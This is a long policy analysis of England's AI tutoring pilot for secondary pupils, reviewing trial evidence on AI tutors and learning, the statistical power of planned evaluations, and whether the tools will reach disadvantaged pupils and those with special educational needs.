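The most likely explanation is cognitive offloading, since pupils could leave the thinking to the chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found signs of it outside an experiment, in records from ALEKS, an American maths platform used in schools and universities. Students can easily paste a text problem into a chatbot, but not one that requires a graph. After ChatGPT's release, they spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. In supervised tests, where cheating was harder, they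 also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph ones. The records do not show which students used a chatbot, but few other changes would have affected only the problems that are easy to paste. Four of the researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

Offloading work to AI affects reading as well. Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft Research had 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 study two passages, then tested them three days later. Business Weekly's *Microsoft backs Cambridge study warning against over-reliance on AI in class* (2026) reported that pupils who took notes understood and remembered more than those who relied on AI alone. Pupils who combined notes with AI also did better than those who used only AI, so the problem was giving up note-taking rather than having access to AI.

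Access to AI sometimes makes no measurable difference. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of trials, describes one in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto for a little over half an hour. One group could browse the web, another could use ChatGPT, and a third could use ChatGPT and was given advice on how to learn from it. Neither ChatGPT group did clearly better or worse than the browsing group on an unaided test (effect sizes of 0.04 and −0.12). The students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions, which suggests they were reading its explanations instead of doing the exercises.

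### What the Stanford review found

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published the broadest careful review in November 2026. Of the 1,686 papers on AI in education in their library, only 52 met their standard for evidence of cause and effect. They had added 868 papers since their previous review, and 201 of these described experiments or similar designs. An AI model screened those 201 and passed 97 to human reviewers, who accepted 32.

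The review separates using AI to produce work from using it to learn. Students who had AI write their essays or solve their problems often did worse later when they worked without it. Results were better when AI explained material, guided practice or commented on students' own work, but only some studies found gains, and others found no advantage over static materials or an ordinary practice website. Walker and colleagues concluded that neither kind of use consistently improved learning.

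One American trial in the review, by Contractor and Reyes, suggests why the same chatbot can produce both patterns. In the trial, 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject with either AI or traditional resources, and the AI group knew more both immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who mostly asked the AI for explanations kept more of their gains than those who mostly had it draft their essays. But the students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested to begin with.

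There is little evidence on whether the learning lasts. Some American studies found that gains lasted for between three days and a week, but none of the 52 papers established that they lasted longer. A Year 9 pupil who starts using a tutor in September will not sit GCSEs for more than two and a half years.

The review also draws mostly on studies of university students. Of the 28 new papers on tools for students, only five came from American schools. It covers papers published by June 2026, so it leaves out the later trials of Medly and the GRE tutors. Both trials would have made its findings somewhat more favourable to AI, but neither followed learners long enough to show whether gains last.

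### Should a tutor hold back the answer?

The Turkish trial supports the DfE's rule that a tool should give hints before a full solution, but later research is less clear-cut. Cao and colleagues, whose study is in the Stanford review, gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on a set of exercises. Students who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better on the final test than those who got encouragement and hints first, even though the hints group put in more mental effort.

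Another trial in the review required American university students to attempt a task before they could use AI and found no significant benefit. In Germany, Fütterer and colleagues gave 241 pupils in the equivalent of Years 8 to 10 either ordinary ChatGPT or a version that added prompts about either study strategies or the value of the subject. Neither set of prompts produced significantly more learning.

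These studies do not justify letting a homework tutor give pupils answers. A 14-year-old with a worksheet due the next morning has a very good reason to copy an answer without reading the explanation, but Cao's participants had little reason to, because they had signed up for a study and were not being marked on homework. Still, the results suggest that withholding an answer does not in itself teach anything. A pupil who is completely lost may learn more from a clear explanation than from a fourth hint.

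What pupils have to do after they get help may matter more. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a maths practice platform for American middle schools, which teach pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. The tutor produced a significant gain on the practised material only when pupils had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. Under that rule, a pupil who copied one answer would still have to solve the next three. Even so, the tutor produced no significant overall improvement in a delayed test.

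### AI inside a lesson or course

Some of the more encouraging results come from programmes in which teachers decided how pupils would use the AI. In Nigeria, the World Bank tested a six-week after-school English programme for pupils in the first year of senior secondary school. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then used GPT-4, while teachers set the tasks and guided them. De Simone and colleagues reported in *From chalkboards to chatbots* (2025) that English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils not in the programme. The programme also gave pupils extra lessons, a teacher and computer access, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from Copilot.

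A trial in Sierra Leone dealt with part of this problem by using the AI in normal lessons. Google's LearnLM team and partners randomly assigned 48 maths classes, with 1,763 pupils in total, either to use Gemini's guided mode in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to carry on as usual. Walker and colleagues list the trial among the studies that found immediate gains. Pupils again worked in pairs, with goals set by the teacher and class discussions, which is quite different from a teenager using a tutor alone at home.

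*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which university lecturers built whatever AI tools they thought would help. Most chose several functions, such as coaching that asked questions, extra practice and simulated business meetings. The trial covered 7,200 students over three terms, and classes were randomly assigned to start using their AI immediately or wait a term. The researchers compared changes in supervised exam results with those of earlier years.

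Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers weighted each class equally and by 0.32 when they weighted each student equally. Both effects are large compared with the median of 0.10 that Li and colleagues cite for randomised trials in schools. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges that start at 0.02 and 0.06, because they depend on a few dozen classes rather than 7,200 students assigned individually. The researchers could not determine from the trial which of the lecturers' many ideas worked. One of the researchers is Bastani, who also led the Turkish study.

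The result was the opposite at the University of Maryland, where Jing Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the university's own AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades. Li and colleagues would attribute this to the tool being designed centrally, without lecturers shaping it for their own classes. That is plausible, but no trial has yet tested it by randomly assigning teachers either to design their own tool or to receive a standard one. If this explanation is right, a national standard should leave teachers plenty of control over what their pupils' tutor does.

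Liu also studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor that 6,000 pupils in Arizona could use during the 2025-26 school year. Teachers chose the problems and which pupils got them. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the end-of-year test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. The study was not randomised, and pupils who do more maths practice may be keener on maths to begin with. The same doubt applies to Medly's finding that pupils who answered more questions got higher marks.

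Half of the Arizona pupils reached two problems a week, a good rate for education software. Only 6% used Goblins for half an hour or more a week, whereas the EEF found human tuition most effective at an hour and a half or more. An adult who has booked a session can fetch a pupil who doesn't turn up.

### Old models and flattering averages

The best-known trials used models that developers have since replaced. The Turkish and Harvard studies used GPT-4 in 2023, the Nigerian study used Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, in 2024, and Google and Eedi's trial used a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. By September 2026, Google had released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Northcutt and colleagues note that the Flash models' score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computer tasks, rose from 76% to 89% over the previous four months.

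GPT-4 often made mistakes on the Turkish pupils' maths exercises, and a current model would make far fewer. But a more accurate model gives pupils better answers to copy, so the finding about offloading is likely to remain true for longer than any finding about errors. A more capable model may not teach better, either. In the GRE study, participants learned about as much with Gemini 3.5 Flash as with GPT-5.5 Pro, at a twentieth of the cost.

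Averaging many trials does little to make up for the shortage of good ones, because pooling weak studies does not correct their flaws and makes their results look more precise than they are. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of studies that pool other research on AI in education. All 39 had reached a positive conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

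Selective publication could also make AI tutors look better than they are, since a company has little reason to advertise a trial in which its product failed. Accelerate, the American non-profit that commissioned the Goblins study, is trying to prevent this. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), it promises a summary of every evaluation it commissioned for the 2025-26 school year, including disappointing and inconclusive ones.

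### Can the five months carry over to AI?

Converting the AI results with the EEF's table seems to give an answer. All the results below come from tests that learners took without the AI.

| Study | Learners and length | Effect size | Months on the EEF's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues | GCSE pupils, about two hours over four weeks | 0.33 | 4 |
| De Simone and colleagues | Nigerian pupils, six weeks after school | 0.23 (English) | 3 |
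| Li and colleagues | University students, a full term | 0.26 to 0.32 | 3 to 4 |
| Goblins, in Barshay | Arizona pupils, a school year | 0.11 (not a randomised trial) | 2 |
| Nottingham trial, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | University students, one session | 0.04 and −0.12 | No clear effect |

None of these results reaches five months. Medly's result of four months is not comparable with the EEF's average for human tuition in secondary schools, although that is also four months. Medly's pupils were supposed to spend two hours revising a single topic, such as electrolysis, and then took a test on that topic, so the result does not mean they learned four months' worth of GCSE science. An effect size measures how far apart two groups are on a particular test, and it is much easier to raise scores on a narrow test than on one covering a whole course.

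The number of months also depends on who converts the result, so ministers could cite a larger gain from AI tutoring without a new trial. Accelerate equated the Goblins result with about three extra months, while the EEF's table gives two. In Nigeria, the researchers calculated that an overall gain of 0.31, which included digital skills and knowledge of AI, was worth between one and a half and two years of ordinary schooling there. On the EEF's table, it would be worth four months.

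Another reason the figure for human tutoring does not apply to AI tutoring is that it describes regular sessions with an adult who has time set aside for one pupil. Much of the benefit may come from that arrangement rather than from the explanations. An AI tutor might explain things equally well and still do less for a pupil who opens it twice a term. It could also do more in total than a human tutor, because it costs so little that a school could offer it to every pupil all year. The trials so far have not shown which effect is larger.

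The closest thing to a fair test is a trial that Eedi Labs planned for April to June 2026. It was due to assign 1,200 pupils in Years 8 to 10 to static help, a human tutor or one of two AI tutors, and to measure their progress with a standardised maths test that Eedi did not write. Eedi does not appear to have published the results by early December. Even a good result would need careful interpretation, because human tutors were again due to supervise the AI's messages. The EEF's trials of guided AI without that supervision will not start until 2027.

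## How the pilot will be tested, and what the tests can show

i.AI has promised to measure the impact of the pioneers' tools through "rigorous, real-world trials in schools", including in the DfE's EdTech Testbed. According to *AI Classroom Tutors*, it wants evidence on how teachers and pupils use the tools and on how much different pupils learn, including disadvantaged ones.

The rest of the plan would produce weaker evidence. Companies design the tools with partner schools, pupils were to start using them under supervision in summer 2026, and each company is to report on its own tool's impact. DSIT asked for partner schools for "co-design activity" and let companies choose them. This is a sensible way to improve a product, because a school that already likes the company will put up with faults and explain them, but a poor way to find out how the product would do in an ordinary school. DSIT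 might bring in extra schools from September 2026, but only "as needed".

### What had started by December 2026

In January the DfE expected trials in secondary schools later in the year, according to The Independent's *AI tutoring to be introduced across UK schools* (2026). As of early December, the government does not appear to have published the number of schools or pupils using the tools, the names of the partner schools or any results. It has not named an independent evaluator or released an evaluation plan, so nobody outside the programme knows what test the pupils will take or who they will be compared with.

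The entry rules imply about 4,000 pupils, but that figure counts everyone enrolled in the right year groups. A company could meet the rule while working with only two classes.

Officials may have an unpublished plan. Publishing it before the results would stop anyone from choosing the most favourable measure afterwards. A tool with no effect, judged on ten unrelated measures, has about a one-in-five chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on at least one of them. Eedi, one of the pioneers, registered its 2026 trial in advance.

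### The EdTech Testbed

The Department for Education (DfE) launched a small version of the Testbed in May 2025, according to *AI in education*. It put just over £1 million into a pilot of about nine months, in which schools would test each product for six to 12 weeks. The DfE's *Expression of Interest* asked companies to share data from their systems and take part in "light-touch evaluation". One purpose of the pilot was to learn how to design a testbed, and the DfE commissioned a report from the Open Innovation Team on possible designs and the trade-offs between outcomes to measure. FE Week, a newspaper for colleges, could not establish how many schools had taken part.

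According to Contracts Finder's *EdTech Testbed Programme procurement* (2026), the extra £23 million for the expanded scheme covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. The 1,000 or more schools and colleges were due to start in September 2026. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF)'s *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* describes a first stage of up to 100 rapid evaluations and a second stage of up to 15 randomised controlled trials or other robust evaluations of the most promising products. The EEF is investing £7 million in the second stage.

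By late September the DfE had awarded a £14.2 million contract that appears to cover the first stage. The contract is listed in BidSonar's *Smartphone Research Trial* (2026), a page from an index of public contracts. The notice was published in the month schools were due to start, so the Testbed probably had little to report by December.

£7 million is a small budget for fifteen trials, at about £467,000 each. The DfE's randomised trial on smartphones, which BidSonar also lists, costs £1.96 million, so £7 million would pay for only three like it. Even at £467,000 each, separate trials of all eight pioneers' tools would cost £3.7 million, more than the government is paying the companies to develop them.

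The pioneers' tools also have to share the Testbed with products for reducing teachers' workload and supporting pupils with special educational needs. The government does not appear to have said how many of the pioneers' tools will enter the Testbed, or whether any are guaranteed a full trial. A tool would normally have to do well in a rapid evaluation before a full trial, so full-trial results are unlikely before the end of 2027.

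### From teacher feedback to a controlled trial

Teachers in the partner schools can quickly tell whether a tool is usable. They will notice if it teaches a method the class hasn't been taught, or if logging in takes ten minutes of the lesson. But they can't tell by watching whether pupils have learned more than they would have without the tool. In the Turkish trial, even the pupils themselves did not realise that they had learned less with the ordinary chatbot.

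Usage data shows who opens a tool, for how long and when they give up. It can reveal that a tool is failing because nobody uses it, but popularity proves little, since pupils might well prefer the tutor that gives away the most answers. Low use can also mislead. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a trial of Aila, Oak National Academy's AI lesson planner, with 464 teachers in 108 schools. Of the teachers encouraged to use Aila, 19% never did, and use fell over the ten weeks. Yet the group as a whole spent about 49 minutes a week less on planning than the comparison group.

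A rise in test scores after pupils use an AI tutor doesn't show how much the tutor helped, because pupils also learn from their lessons. Suppose a Year 10 class averages 40% on a chemistry test in October and 52% in March, after five months of chemistry lessons and work with an AI tutor. If a similar class without the tutor went from 41% to 51%, the tutor probably added about two of the 12 points. And if the school gave the tutor to pupils because they did badly in October, some would have scored higher in March anyway, because they had been unlucky the first time.

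The DfE has had this problem before. An £850,000 scheme gave schools support with technology in areas such as teacher workload and catching up after the pandemic, and the supported schools improved in all of them. But Schools Week reported that the DfE found "similar improvements" among schools that had received no support in the same areas, so it could not attribute the improvements to the scheme.

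In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The result still depends on what the comparison group does. Teachers in the Aila trial's comparison group could use other AI tools, and pupils in a tutoring trial would probably use them too. The Education Endowment Foundation cites a National Literacy Trust survey in which 66.5% of 13- to 18-year-olds used AI to support their literacy and learning. A trial in 2027 would therefore partly measure how much a pioneer's tool helps beyond what pupils already get from ChatGPT, which a school needs to know when deciding whether to pay for it.

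A trial also needs a product that stays roughly the same throughout, but the government is paying the pioneers to change theirs quickly. If a company rewrites its tutor's instructions every fortnight, a three-month trial will average the results of about six versions. Keeping one version unchanged for those three months would take up a third of the contract period.

### How many schools a trial needs

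Researchers often assign whole schools either to use a tool or to go without it, because pupils in the same school share teachers and talk to one another. These trials need many schools because pupils at the same school tend to get similar results. The fiftieth pupil from one school therefore adds much less information than the first pupil from a new school.

The intra-school correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. Suppose a trial has 40 schools with 50 pupils in each, and half of the schools get the tool. If the correlation is 0.15, the 2,000 pupils provide about as much statistical information as 240 pupils from 240 different schools.

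By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(4 × [correlation + (1 − correlation) ÷ pupils per school] ÷ number of schools)

For the 40 schools, this gives:

2.8 × √(4 × [0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 50] ÷ 40) = 2.8 × √0.0167 ≈ 0.36

The smallest effect that a trial of this size could reliably detect is 0.36 standard deviations, which equals five months of progress on the EEF's table. The trial could reliably detect the gain that ministers cited in January, but it would often fail to detect the four-month gain that the EEF reports for human one-to-one tuition in secondary schools.

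A pre-test lets researchers detect smaller effects. If pupils' earlier scores explain half the variation in their later ones, both between schools and within them, researchers can remove that half. The smallest detectable effect then falls to 0.36 × √0.5, or about 0.26, which is equivalent to three months' progress. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of schools, with 50 pupils in each.

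| Number of schools | Smallest detectable effect without a pre-test | With a pre-test that explains half the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 (more than five months) | 0.51 (more than five months) |
| 40 | 0.36 (five months) | 0.26 (three months) |
| 80 | 0.26 (three months) | 0.18 (two months) |
| 260 | 0.14 (two months) | 0.10 (two months) |

If 1,000 schools and colleges were split evenly among 100 products, each rapid evaluation in the Testbed would have ten. An evaluation that size could show that a product is unusable, but if it assigned whole schools to use the product or not, it could easily miss a worthwhile gain in learning. Detecting an effect size of 0.10, which Li and colleagues gave as the median for randomised trials in schools, would take about 260 schools.

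Adding schools helps more than adding pupils. Testing 100 pupils instead of 50 in each of the 40 schools improves the figure without a pre-test only from 0.36 to 0.35. Spreading the original 2,000 pupils over 80 schools improves it to 0.27.

### Why eight small pilots cannot rank eight tools

A pioneer with four partner schools would learn almost nothing by giving the tool to two and comparing them with the other two. With 125 pupils per school and a good pre-test, this comparison could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.8 or more, and that figure is optimistic because the formula assumes many schools.

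Randomly assigning pupils within each school would work far better. Comparing 250 pupils who have the tool with 250 schoolmates who don't removes the effect of differences between schools, and lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 0.16, or two months of progress. Some pupils would share logins, which would make the tool look less effective than it is, and the result might not hold outside the four schools the company picked. Still, each pioneer could find out whether its tool does better than usual practice in those schools.

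Ranking the tools is much harder, because each result has its own margin of error. Suppose all eight companies run that trial perfectly, and all eight tools have the same true effect of 0.20. Chance alone would typically put the best result at about 0.28 and the worst at about 0.12. The EEF's table translates those results into four months of progress and two, so an official could easily conclude that one tool was twice as good as another. The trials could reliably detect a real difference between two particular tools only if it were at least about 0.23, which is more than the whole effect in this example.

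The pilots will probably also differ in subject, year group and test, and the tools with the narrowest tests will tend to look best. Officials could fairly compare two or three maths tutors by assigning pupils in the same schools to different tutors and giving everyone the same test. There is no obvious way to do this with a maths tutor and a French one.

Finding out whether a tool narrows the attainment gap takes even more pupils. If 150 of a pioneer's 500 pupils were eligible for free school meals, the tool would have to help them by about 0.36 more than it helped their classmates before the trial could reliably detect the difference. Combining eight such trials would reduce this to about 0.13. The combined result would show whether the tools narrow the gap on average, but not which ones do, and all eight companies would have to follow one plan. Earlier research is not much help. Education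 Business' *Evidence gap on benefits of classroom technology shown* reports that almost none of 56 research reviews explored differences by socio-economic background.

### How far to trust the companies' own reports

The companies' reports may well be the first evidence to appear, since their contracts end in March 2027. A DfE-funded pilot has already found serious weaknesses in what education technology companies say about their products.

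The Chartered College of Teaching ran this pilot, the EdTech Evidence Board, from April 2025 to March 2026. A small number of companies submitted portfolios of evidence, which a trained panel reviewed against criteria (Chartered College of Teaching, *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria*, 2026). The Chartered College had consulted suppliers, schools and colleges on the criteria, and hoped that companies would start to gather evidence as part of product development (Chartered College of Teaching, *Edtech Evidence Board Project*).

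The findings came out in September 2026. Lucas (2026) reported in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'* that many companies made claims about their products' impact, but that most of these claims were "impossible to substantiate". The evidence was often "fragmented" and did not match what schools and colleges needed.

A company may be right that its users improve by a grade even if it can't substantiate the claim because it has no record of how similar pupils did without the product. But these companies had agreed to let a panel examine their evidence, so the industry's usual standard of evidence may be even lower.

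The pioneers Eedi and Medly start from a better position because both have tested their products in randomised trials. But any pioneer hoping for a national contract has a strong reason to present its results favourably. Officials could make the reports more useful by requiring every company to state how many pupils started, how many finished and what the comparison group did. They could also give the raw data to an independent evaluator.

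### The EEF's trials in 2027

The largest randomised trials of pupils' use of AI now planned in England will test general products, not the pioneers' tools. In June 2026 the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) opened a £2.5 million fund to fill an "urgent evidence gap" on how generative AI affects learning. Kenney (2026), in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*, reported that the EEF was especially interested in cognitive offloading and in the effects on disadvantaged pupils. On 27 November the EEF invited schools to join three trials.

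| Pupils and subject | What the researchers will compare | What they will measure | Maximum number of schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9 maths homework | Gemini's guided mode or usual homework support, for six weeks | Maths knowledge, in a test taken in class | 51 |
| Year 10 science revision | Guided Copilot or Gemini, the standard mode, or revision without AI | Results in a test without AI, one to two weeks after a revision session | 63 |
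| Year 9 biology | Learning with or without AI tools | Learning, what pupils remember about three weeks later, and how well they judge when to leave a task to AI | 20 |

The research company Verian will run the maths trial, and the Behavioural Insights Team will run the science trial. The University of Leeds will run the biology trial with University College London and the National Centre for Social Research.

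The EEF's announcement does not specify whether the researchers will assign schools, classes or pupils. If Verian assigned whole schools, with 50 pupils in each and a pre-test as good as the one above, a trial with 51 schools could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.23. The science trial has three groups, so each comparison between two of them would involve only about 42 of its 63 schools, and the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 0.25. Both effects are equivalent to three months of additional progress. Assigning classes or pupils within schools would allow the trials to detect smaller effects, while recruiting fewer schools would limit them to detecting larger ones.

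Neither trial can show whether the pioneers' tools work, because those tools may differ from the tested ones in their instructions, curriculum material and ways of involving the teacher. The results will still matter to the pioneers. If Gemini's guided mode improves maths homework, a company selling a specialist maths tutor will have to show that its product does better than one many pupils could use already. The science trial will test whether a guided mode is better than a standard one, which is close to the question behind the DfE's rule against giving answers too soon.

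The EEF plans the research for spring and summer 2027, and the government wants tools in schools by the end of that year. The Aila trial took place in the autumn term of 2025, and the EEF published the results no earlier than June 2026, about six months after the term ended. At that pace, a trial that finishes in July 2027 would have results in early 2028.

### Waiting for results or releasing the tools in stages

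When ministers announced the plan, experts told Chantler-Hicks that AI tutoring needed more research. There is a good case for waiting until some of it is done. Pupils can learn less with a badly designed AI tool, as happened in the Turkish trial, and a useless one takes time from lessons or homework that would have taught them something. The National Tutoring Programme had much better evidence behind it when it went national than AI tutors have now, but its measured gains were small. Once most schools have bought an AI tutor and trained their staff, it will also be harder to find a comparison group or to admit that the tool doesn't work.

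Waiting has disadvantages too. On the government's figures, roughly 150,000 pupils on free school meals finish Year 11 each year, and they cannot benefit from a tool that arrives after they leave. Most teenagers already use AI for their learning, so holding back a tutor designed for schools may leave them with an ordinary chatbot. Developers will also have replaced the models under test before the results come out, so someone who insists on evidence about the current version could wait forever. In *Generation Ready*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Crowley-Carbery and West (2026) argue that governments have got most of what they can from traditional policies, while the attainment gap remains "alarmingly wide". This is a reason to try something new, but it doesn't show that AI tutors are the right choice.

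A staged release could address much of both arguments if the government chose the order by lottery. If 260 schools asked for an AI tutor, the DfE could randomly pick 130 to start at the end of 2027 and give the tool to the rest a year later. With a common test and a good pre-test, the first year would be a trial that could detect an effect size of about 0.10, far smaller than any pioneer could reliably detect in its partner schools. Li and colleagues used a shorter version of this design in their university trial.

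The lottery would be unfair to some pupils, since those in Year 11 at the second group of schools would leave before their school got the tool. It would also be hard to enforce, because the DfE could not easily stop these schools from buying a similar tutor in the meantime. The DfE could, however, offer them free use later in return for waiting.

Officials would have to decide beforehand what result would stop the release. Despite Acland-Hood's assurance to MPs, the DfE does not appear to have published what would count as the tools not working. It could, for example, set a minimum gain on a test taken without AI and a limit on how far disadvantaged pupils may fall behind their classmates. If it waits for the results, companies and officials who have already spent a year on the tools will decide whether a gain of 0.05 is good enough.

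## Whether the tools will reach disadvantaged pupils, and what teachers and tutors would do

Since January, ministers have said that AI tutoring tools could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. That figure is the number of pupils on free school meals in the year groups concerned. The government does not appear to have published an estimate of how many of them will use a tool.

### Where the 450,000 comes from

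The UK government's January figure of 450,000 covered pupils on free school meals in Years 9 to 11, an average of 150,000 in each year group. State schools in England have somewhat more than 600,000 pupils in each of these years, and about a quarter of all pupils are eligible for free school meals (DSIT's tender put the national average at 25.7%). The January figure was therefore close to the total number eligible. It made no allowance for schools that turn the tools down or pupils who never open them.

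In April the UK government kept its figure of 450,000 pupils but applied it to Years 9 and 10 alone, which together have 300,000 eligible pupils at the January rate. The April announcement gave the year groups and the total in separate paragraphs, but Kenney reported the DfE's claim as 450,000 pupils a year across those two year groups. i.AI's page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, repeats the number without naming any year groups.

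A change in the rules could explain part of the difference. In 2025 the government announced that all children in households on Universal Credit would qualify for free school meals from September 2026, and it expected more than 500,000 extra children to benefit. If they were spread evenly over about a dozen year groups, each would gain some 40,000 eligible pupils, bringing the total for Years 9 and 10 to nearly 400,000. But the April announcement did not mention the change, and officials may have reused the old number. The larger group would also include pupils from families with higher incomes than before, so a tool could reach many more eligible pupils without reaching more of the poorest.

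### From eligible to helped

A pupil on free school meals gains from the programme only if her school adopts a tool, she has a device and an internet connection, and she logs in, keeps using the tool and learns from it.

Schools may hesitate over the price, which the government has not announced. AI companies often charge by the token, so a school's bill can rise with use. In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), from the first hearing of its inquiry into AI in education, Kester Brewin, a former teacher now at the Institute for the Future of Work, warned that the price could spike like that of oil. Schools with money to spare could pay for more, but others might have to switch the tutor off, perhaps just before exams, when pupils need it most. The DfE could prevent this by negotiating a fixed price per pupil.

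Access at home matters because the DfE expects pupils to use the tools mainly for homework. Josh Hillman of the Nuffield Foundation, which funds research on education, told the same hearing that around 45% of families with children lack the devices, connectivity and digital skills they need, and that this mainly affects low-income families. His figure comes from research on a "minimum digital living standard", which covers a household's needs in general. A family can fall short of that standard and still own a phone that a pupil could use to open an AI tutor, so the share of pupils with no access at all is probably well below 45%. But it is hard to write an essay or set out algebra on a phone, and some pupils share a laptop with siblings who also have homework.

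Mobile coverage is also uneven. Caroline Voaden, an MP on the committee, said her constituency ranked 610th out of 650 for mobile connectivity.

The government's response to the digital divide is an extra £325 million for school connectivity by 2029-30. This money improves connections in school buildings, so it does not directly help pupils doing homework at home. Schools have until 2030 to meet six digital standards, including one for broadband, according to *AI in education*. Some schools may therefore have an AI tutor two or more years before their connection can support a full class using it.

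Pupils are also unlikely to use their own phones for tutoring at school. In January Phillipson reportedly told headteachers that schools should be phone-free all day, even for calculations and research, although she said "AI learning tools are different" (The Independent). A pupil without a good device at home would need to use a school computer, for instance in a homework club. The £325 million could help if the school also has a room, enough computers and someone to supervise.

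Some pupils will not want to use the tools even if they have access. Will Akrigg of the King's Trust, a youth charity, told MPs that young people from the most disadvantaged backgrounds were less confident about using AI and more pessimistic about its effect on their careers. Others may object on principle. When the committee visited Estonia, which has embraced AI in education, it found that schools had to plan for students who refused to use AI.

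Persuading pupils to keep using the tool is probably the hardest step. David Monis-Weston, a former maths and physics teacher who works on AI at the non-profit Purposeful Ventures, told MPs that many promising early studies had limited their results to the children who used the tool properly. Those children tended to have the resilience and support to do well. The Arizona study of Goblins included everyone who had access, and few of them used the tutor for long.

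This table uses rough numbers to show how much each step could matter. The shares for schools and home access are guesses, and the two shares for use come from Arizona.

| Step | Share | Pupils on free school meals |
|---|---|---|
| In Years 9 and 10 | All | 300,000 |
| School adopts a tool | 60% of these | 180,000 |
| Pupil can use it at home | 75% of those in adopting schools | 135,000 |
| Pupil solves at least two problems a week | 50% of those with access | 67,500 |
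| Pupil uses it for half an hour or more a week | 6% of those with access | 8,100 |

On these assumptions, persuading every school in England to adopt a tool would raise the last figure only from 8,100 to 13,500. Keeping the same schools but getting 30% of the pupils who have access to use the tool for half an hour a week would raise it to 40,500. The government has committed to making the tools available, which mostly affects the second row. Third Space Learning, which sells an AI tutor, argues in *Getting Pupils To Engage With AI Tutors In Schools* that schools should now ask which tutors pupils will use well enough to learn, especially if the aim is to narrow gaps.

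### How a tool that helps everyone can widen the gap

Suppose pupils on free school meals average 40 marks on a test and other pupils average 50. Suppose also that an AI tutor adds four marks, but only for pupils who use it regularly. If 20% of pupils on free school meals and 40% of the others use it regularly, the first group's average rises by 0.8 marks and the second's by 1.6. Both groups do better, but the gap grows from 10 marks to 10.8.

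The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| What happens | Pupils on free school meals | Other pupils | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the tutor | 40.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Everyone has it, and other pupils use it twice as much | 40.8 | 51.6 | 10.8 |
| As above, but other pupils gain only two marks because they already have help | 40.8 | 50.8 | 10.0 |
| Everyone has it, and supervised sessions raise regular use among poorer pupils to 60% | 42.4 | 51.6 | 9.2 |
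| Only pupils on free school meals have it, and 20% use it regularly | 40.8 | 50.0 | 9.2 |

Ministers' case for the programme resembles the case in the third row, where better-off pupils gain less because they already have private tutors. This effect is probably weaker than ministers suggest. The Sutton Trust found only a modest difference in private tutoring between the best-off and worst-off households, and there was no sign in the Medly trial that poorer pupils gained more.

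The last two rows have the same gap, but pupils in both groups score higher when everyone has the tutor and the school makes an extra effort to get poorer pupils using it. Restricting the tool to pupils on free school meals would also be awkward, because a teacher could not set homework on it for the whole class, and pupils could tell who was poor by seeing who had a login. It makes more sense to give everyone the tool and reserve places in supervised sessions for those least likely to use it at home, as long as the school can staff the sessions.

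John Roberts, interim chief executive of Oak National Academy, told MPs that he was a senior responsible owner of the tutoring programme, an official answerable for its delivery. He said that higher attainers benefited more in some of the trials he had seen, and lower attainers in others. He attributed this more to how people designed, introduced and targeted a tool than to its AI model. If he is right, the pioneers could narrow the gap in some schools and widen it in others with the same software.

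### Pupils with special educational needs

The government required every bidder to show that its product would be accessible, inclusive and usable for pupils with different needs. This also matters for the programme's main aim, because pupils with special educational needs are more likely than others to be on free school meals. Nav Sanghara, who runs the Woodland Academy Trust, said in the April announcement that the emphasis on disadvantaged pupils, including those with special needs, could support "greater equity" if the government implemented the programme well.

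Designers can easily build in assumptions that don't fit these pupils. Eedi's 2025 tutor used brief, simple language for pupils with a low predicted score. A dyslexic pupil who is good at maths would have a high predicted score, so the tutor would have had no instruction to keep its messages short. The safety standards raise similar problems. If a pupil dictates an answer through separate software, the tool might register it as pasted text, which the DfE treats as a possible sign of cognitive offloading. A pupil who needs extra time could reach a hard session limit halfway through a problem.

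Each of these faults is fairly easy to fix once somebody notices it. In *Adaptive Systems, Adapted Children*, Zalar raises the deeper worry that children may have to adapt to the technology. She argues that once developers have settled on a model of how pupils learn, they design with teachers and test for safety without questioning that model. For example, an AI tutor that requires pupils to master each step before the next might keep sending an autistic pupil with uneven knowledge back to material she finds easy.

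Commercial incentives make this worse. Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University in Australia, told MPs that work on special needs attracts little money because it is not very profitable. Roberts agreed but thought AI could bring real benefits through assistive technology, such as tools that read text aloud or take dictation. A government contract could pay for features that companies neglect.

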